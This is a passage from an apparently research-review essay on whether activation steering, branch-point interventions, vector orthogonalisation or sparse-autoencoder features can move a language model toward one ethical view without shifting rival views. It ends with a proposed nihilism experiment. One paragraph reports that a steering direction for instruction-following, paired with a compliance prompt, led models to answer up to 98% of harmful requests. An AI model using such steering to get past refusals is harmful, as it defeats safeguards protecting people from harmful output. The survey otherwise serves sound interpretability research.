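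The grading is a bigger concern. Xu and Sun had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade a subset of the answers, but no people checked the scores. The two graders agreed fairly well on the utilitarian score, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.68, but the correlations for the Kantian score were only 0.22 to 0.34. Claude's Kantian scores were also 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average.

Both graders put prompting far above the margin and the re-graded vectors below it, so they can at least detect a large difference between Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. They may miss a small one, because each criterion has only three levels and a slight shift in emphasis from welfare to duty may not change any of them. The data therefore rule out a useful amount of steering at the strengths in the main test more convincingly than they rule out any difference at all. In OLMo and Qwen, even the direction of the effect is uncertain,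 because the graders disagreed about whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score.

The scores also cover only the reasons a model writes down. If a vector changed the model's verdict in dilemmas where Kantians and utilitarians disagree, but not its stated reasons, this test would not detect the change.

### Does the result carry over to nihilism and utilitarianism?

Xu and Sun did not test moral nihilism, and a limited search found no study that builds vectors for both nihilism and utilitarianism and scores the same answers for both views. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* comes closest. Its 36 datasets include utilitarianism, deontology and the belief that life has no meaning, but not moral nihilism, and it tests each vector only on that vector's own dataset.

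Some of the result probably carries over. A nihilism vector built by contrasting "answer as a moral nihilist" with a neutral instruction will most likely contain the request to adopt a standpoint, since even economic and legal instructions contain a similar request. A rise in the nihilism score would then, by itself, be poor evidence that the vector delivers nihilism. The same applies to a utilitarian vector when nihilism is the rival view.

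The size of the shared component is much harder to guess. Kantians and utilitarians both apply a moral standard to the case, while a nihilist denies that there is one, so the nihilism vector may point in a rather different direction. The pair could be more like the two tones than the two ethical theories. It is also possible that the shared component encourages a model to apply *some* moral standard. If so, it would work against nihilism, and a nihilism vector might make answers more moralistic. A similar reversal occurred with OLMo, whose utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score.

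The result does not explain the overlap in activation units that Cintas and colleagues found, because the statements they used contain no instruction to apply a view.

A direct test would be easy to run. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that about 150 examples are enough for a stable vector on most datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the persona study had at least 300 matching statements of nihilism. Alternatively, one could reuse Xu and Sun's dilemmas and add a definition of nihilism. The grader would need new criteria, such as whether the answer denies that the act is right or wrong and whether it reaches its conclusion without assuming a moral standard.

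The positive control in the competing-target test needs the most care, because an instruction to apply one view has to lower the score for the other. A nihilist can still have the goal of maximising welfare, so a model that follows the nihilist instruction perfectly may still recommend whatever serves that goal. If the grader counts that as utilitarian reasoning, prompting will fail to separate the two views, and the test will provide no evidence about the vectors. To avoid this, the grader would have to count a response as utilitarian only if it claims that maximising welfare is *right*, which a nihilist must reject.

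## Can a model be moved to one ethical view without moving its neighbours?

Even instructing a model to apply one ethical view moves the rival view in the opposite direction. A developer would want this when the two views compete to supply the reasons in one answer, and an edit that moved both the same way would be a failure. Nihilism and utilitarianism are a harder case, because a developer may want to change whether a model calls acts right without changing the weight it gives to welfare.

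### Steering along the difference

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors consist mostly of a shared component, so an obvious remedy is to subtract one from the other and steer with only the difference. The difference is about half as long as either vector, so there is room to amplify it.

Xu and Sun tested this on eight dilemmas. Without rescaling, the difference vector was about a tenth as selective as prompting. A random vector of the same length as the original Kantian vector was as selective as the difference vector, because it also shifts answers towards Kantian ethics.

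Amplifying the difference to four times its natural length raised its selectivity to between 19% and 43% of prompting's, while a random vector of similar length reached at most 13%. The best result without a serious loss of quality was between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity in each model. At eight times the natural length, selectivity rose to just under half of prompting's in Llama and Qwen, but coherence or factual accuracy fell by more than the researchers allowed (0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). Every OLMo answer ran on until it hit the length limit.

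Averaging over many dilemmas could have blurred the difference. To check, the researchers also gave each test dilemma its own vector, the difference between the model's states under the Kantian and utilitarian instructions for that dilemma. These vectors worked no better, so a larger set of construction dilemmas would probably not help much.

The figure of a quarter to four tenths also depends on the grader. In Llama and OLMo, the second grader scored edits in the positive direction, presumably towards Kant, at or below zero. Averaging the results of steering in both directions would be an easy improvement. If the vector's real effect is 0.2 and any disturbance adds 0.1 towards Kant, steering towards Kant shifts the answers by 0.3 and steering towards utilitarianism shifts them by 0.1 the other way, so the average is the real effect of 0.2.

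### Intervening where two views diverge

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, look for places where a model processes utilitarianism and deontology together and then separately. They call these places branch points, and find them in three older chat models as follows:

1. They train a probe on each attention head, using the deontology and utilitarianism questions of the ETHICS benchmark, and keep the heads that predict the labels well for both.
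2. They take the direction that the model's output layer uses for the first token of "deontology" and select the MLP units whose input weights point that way. They do the same for "utilitarianism".
3. A layer is a branch point if it has shared heads but the two sets of MLP units differ.
4. To make the model more utilitarian, they work out what values the deontology-only units would have if the shared heads were silent, and give the units those values. The other units still receive the shared heads' signal.

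The method is less local than this suggests. The researchers set the threshold in step 3 so that any difference between the two sets counts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 25 of the 32 layers have shared heads, and in one layer 23 of the 32 heads are shared. Closing either branch changes about a fifth of the MLP units in each layer.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They asked for a verdict and a one-sentence reason that opens by naming one of the two theories, then measured how probable "utilitarianism" was compared with "deontology":

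| Model | No intervention | Deontology branch closed | Utilitarianism branch closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Llama and Yi move as intended, but Vicuna moves in the wrong direction. Closing its deontology branch makes it less utilitarian, although the researchers describe this as a milder response.

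### Setting the mixture

The second half of the method controls how utilitarian an answer is. Yuan and colleagues record activations with each branch closed, then use common spatial patterns, a technique from brain-signal analysis, to find two directions. Utilitarian activations vary a lot along the first direction while deontological ones vary little, and the reverse is true along the second.

Suppose that across many dilemmas, three activation units have variances of 4, 1 and 100 with the deontology branch closed, and 1, 4 and 100 with the utilitarianism branch closed. If the units vary independently, the ratios are 4, 1/4 and 1, so the method picks the first unit for utilitarianism and the second for deontology. It leaves out the third unit, which varies most, because that unit varies equally in both conditions.

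Let $u$ and $d$ be the two directions, $a = d - u$, and $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ the desired shares of the two views. At every branch-point layer and every new token, the method makes the smallest change to the activation vector $h$ that brings the two readings into the right relation:

$$\Delta h = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\log(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a^\top h}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

where $k$ is a scaling constant, which they set to 1. With $u = (1, 0)$, $d = (0, 1)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, a request for equal shares gives $\Delta h = (-1, 1)$ and a new vector of (2, 2). A request for 80% utilitarianism gives about (2.69, 1.31). Ordinary steering would add the same vector in every case, however utilitarian the activations already were.

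With the new method, the measured share of utilitarianism in Llama was within 5 percentage points of the target at all eleven settings from 0% to 100%. The largest error was 14 points in Vicuna, which needed an extra correction, and 20 points in Yi. A prompt that stated the desired weights did much worse on mixtures. For a target of 70% utilitarianism in Llama, the prompt gave 91% and the new method gave 72%. For a pure view, however, the prompt was within 0.1 points of the target in both models used to compare the methods.

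Steering increased the time needed to generate a token by 52% in Llama, 39% in Yi and 15% in Vicuna. Performance on arithmetic, trivia and translation mostly held up, but it dropped in Vicuna and Yi when the target was close to pure deontology.

### Did the reasoning change or only the label?

These scores cannot show whether an edit moves both views together, because the two shares always add up to 100% and Yuan and colleagues discard answers that analyse both theories. They also choose MLP units by how closely the units align with the theories' names, so the method may partly be steering which name the model writes.

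Two checks suggest that more than the theory's name changes. People read 100 answers each from Llama and Vicuna, and judged that the reason matched the named theory in 81 of Llama's answers and 85 of Vicuna's. This check would be stronger if some names had been deliberately swapped, to catch readers who say yes to everything. The researchers also asked Llama whether respecting rights or maximising welfare should take priority, without naming either theory. With a target of 60% utilitarianism, it chose welfare 60% of the time, and at the two extremes it always chose the intended option. However, this was one question asked 495 times, with welfare as option B.

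Xu and Sun object that the kind of direction common spatial patterns extracts is weak, because a direction between the two views recovers only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity at a single site. But their direction is the difference between two averages, whereas common spatial patterns subtracts the averages first and compares only the remaining variation. The two directions could be quite different, so the objection does not show that the extracted one is weak.

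It also leaves the rest of the method untested. Xu and Sun did not close any branches, and their edits had a fixed size. They did add vectors at three layers at once, but this worked like a stronger edit at one layer, so using more layers is not enough by itself. In Llama, however, the branch-point method's average error fell from about 10 points with one layer to 2 with all layers. Grading Yuan and colleagues' answers separately for each view, with a competing vector as the control, would settle the matter.

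### Removing what two vectors have in common

A developer who wants to leave the rival view alone can subtract from a vector $v$ the part that lies along the rival's vector $w$:

$$v' = v - \frac{v^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

For the earlier example, with nihilism at (3, 1) and utilitarianism at (1, 3), this leaves (2.4, −0.8) for nihilism, which is perpendicular to (1, 3). The plain difference, (2, −2), has a dot product of −4 with (1, 3), so it pushes against utilitarianism.

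Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, show that a vector can still work after such a subtraction. For each of ten basic human values, such as security and achievement, they built one vector from answers where a model expressed the value unprompted and another from answers where a prompt told it to. They then removed each vector's overlap with the other. These are the average gains on value questionnaires when they steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

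| Vector | Six-point questionnaire: whole vector | Six-point questionnaire: unique part | Free answers, ten-point scale: whole vector | Free answers, ten-point scale: unique part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Unprompted | 1.74 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The unique parts of the vectors still steer the model, although they lose about half their effect in free answers. But both vectors in each pair represent the *same* value, so these results do not show that steering can move one value without also moving a rival value.

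They also show that subtracting one vector from another can leave something other than a purified value. The difference between prompted and unprompted vectors was similar for all ten values, and steering along the average difference made the model follow instructions more closely, including instructions *not* to hold a value. Combined with a prompt that encouraged compliance, this steering also led models to answer up to 98% of harmful requests, given nine attempts. Subtracting one instruction-based ethical vector from another should remove much of this instruction-following component, since both presumably contain it.

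*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proves that, under suitable assumptions, one can set the coordinates of several concepts to any values, in any order, without one edit overwriting another. The proof covers only coordinates inside the activation vector, so later layers may still mix the concepts. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering with one of two behaviours' vectors still produced both behaviours after the overlap between the vectors was removed at every layer, so the overlap was not the only cause of the spillover.

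Subtraction can also weaken steering. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), removing a component associated with carrying out a task cut steering success in Gemma-2-9B by about a quarter, from 0.281 to 0.208. If the shared request to apply an ethical view plays a similar role, removing it may make a vector more selective but too weak to be useful.

Better labels or a different layer might sometimes make subtraction unnecessary. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues replaced the single left–right scale with four dimensions: economic, diplomatic, civil and social. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors for a left-leaning concept on one dimension and a right-leaning concept on another had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8, but −0.17 at layer 28. The researchers credit their method with this separation, but they used the finer labels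 at both layers, so the improvement between them must come from depth. They do not report in the main text whether steering a model's economic views also changes its civil ones. At high steering strength, the model's answers became barely readable.

### Steering single features

If a sparse autoencoder had a feature for utilitarianism alone, one could amplify it to move a model toward that view. Experimenters tried something similar in an informal experiment on Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used tools from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to find features that were active for words such as "altruism" and "greater good". They strengthened or weakened each feature while the models answered the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and a longer questionnaire based on it.

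In Llama-3.3, answers about impartial concern for everyone moved more than answers about harming some people to help others. This difference does not establish selective control between ethical views, because both sets of questions measure parts of utilitarianism and the experiment did not score a rival view. The answers about harm also had little room to fall, since they started at 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale.

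Rewording the questions changed Llama-3.3's answers and made them easier to steer. One item states that manipulating and humiliating someone is permissible if it saves countless innocents from harm. The reworded item states that one must risk that harm rather than manipulate the person. Anyone who rejects one statement should accept the other, but the model appeared more willing to accept harming someone to help others on most of the reworded items. A general tendency to disagree could explain this shift. If so, a feature that only made the model more agreeable would look utilitarian on the original items and anti-utilitarian on the reworded ones. Averaging scores across the two versions would help distinguish agreeableness from a change in ethical view.

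The features' labels predicted their effects poorly. Of two features labelled as being about fairness, one might change the answers substantially and the other hardly at all. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes a related distinction between labels that describe when a feature is active and labels that describe what it causes.

Researchers also disagree about how well such features steer in general. Xu and Sun cite a 2025 benchmark, AxBench, in which simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that the autoencoders can perform better than such baselines. Better steering performance would not show that a feature leaves neighbouring views unchanged. A broad view may also have no single feature. The autoencoders that Yu and colleagues used for instruction-tuned models have about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time, so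 utilitarianism could easily be split between narrower features for total welfare, equal concern and trade-offs.

### Prompting and training

In both studies that compared prompting with steering on ethical views, prompting was the most selective method, at least when the target was a single view. This is probably because the model can refer back to the instruction as it generates each word. Prompts are less reliable at controlling degree, with a result of 91% when the target was 70%.

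Xu and Sun point to prefix tuning as a way to combine this advantage with added vectors. Prefix tuning trains vectors that are placed before the prompt, so later tokens can attend to them as they would to the words of an instruction. Neither Xu and Sun nor Yuan and colleagues tested prefix tuning or any other trained edit on ethical views.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, might also work. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that gave two models opposite political preferences by training them on left-leaning and right-leaning text. This shows that training can move models to opposite ends of one scale, but not that it leaves neighbouring opinions unchanged. Training only on utilitarian answers could teach a model to moralise more in general, as adding a utilitarian vector might. Penalising the model for answers that make the same recommendation for Kantian reasons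 should reduce that risk.

### A test for nihilism and utilitarianism

The missing experiment on nihilism and utilitarianism needs to include a third view, cultural relativism, because relativists also deny that universal moral standards exist. Without relativism for comparison, researchers could mistake a vector that represents only this denial for one that represents nihilism.

1. **Write the instructions.** Define each view at about the same length, and add a neutral instruction and a non-moral paragraph of equal length as a placebo.
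2. **Build the vectors.** Average the difference between each instruction and the neutral one over at least 64 dilemmas. Then make a second version of each ethical vector by removing its overlap with the other two and with the placebo. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, $z_t = (I - P)v_t$, where $P$ projects onto the space that the unwanted vectors span.
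3. **Steer.** Use new dilemmas and several strengths, with random vectors as a further control, and stop where answers lose coherence.
4. **Score every answer for all three views.** Credit nihilism for denying that the act is right or wrong, relativism for judging it by a culture's norms, and utilitarianism for claiming that maximising welfare is *right*. Record separately whether the answer recommends the option with the most welfare. Have people check a sample.

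Eight test dilemmas would be too few, since one of Xu and Sun's intervals, based on eight, extended about 0.085 on each side. The width varies inversely with the square root of the number of dilemmas, so narrowing the interval to 0.03 on each side would require about 64.

The second version of the vectors may be short. If the three ethical vectors all had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.875, removing the other two from each vector would leave only 43% of its length, even before removing the placebo. If the similarities were 0.5, it would leave 82%.

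Suppose the experiment gave these changes in score, which are invented:

| Vector added | Nihilism score | Utilitarianism score | Relativism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilism | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| Utilitarianism | −0.05 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Relativism | +0.27 | −0.10 | +0.30 |

Nihilism and utilitarianism look well separated. The nihilism score is 0.35 higher with the nihilism vector than with the utilitarian one, and the utilitarianism score is 0.35 higher with the utilitarian vector than with the nihilism one. But the relativism vector raises the nihilism score almost as much as the nihilism vector does, and the average specificity for nihilism and relativism is only 0.025. These results would show that steering can control whether the model accepts a universal moral standard, but not whether it adopts nihilism in particular.

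Nihilism can be controlled separately only if its vector raises the nihilism score more than either rival vector does, and each rival vector raises its own view's score more than the nihilism vector does. Each difference should be at least 1/12, the margin that Xu and Sun used, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The three instructions must also pass this test, or the scores are too crude to judge the vectors. If all three vectors raised all three scores by similar amounts, the model would probably be responding to a general request for an ethical view. If every difference were reliably below 1/12, that would rule out a useful degree of separation at the strengths tested.

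A final trial would add the nihilism vector to a model instructed to make everyone as happy as possible. If the model can be steered toward nihilism without changing its concern for welfare, it should stop calling acts right or wrong but recommend the option with the most welfare as often as before.
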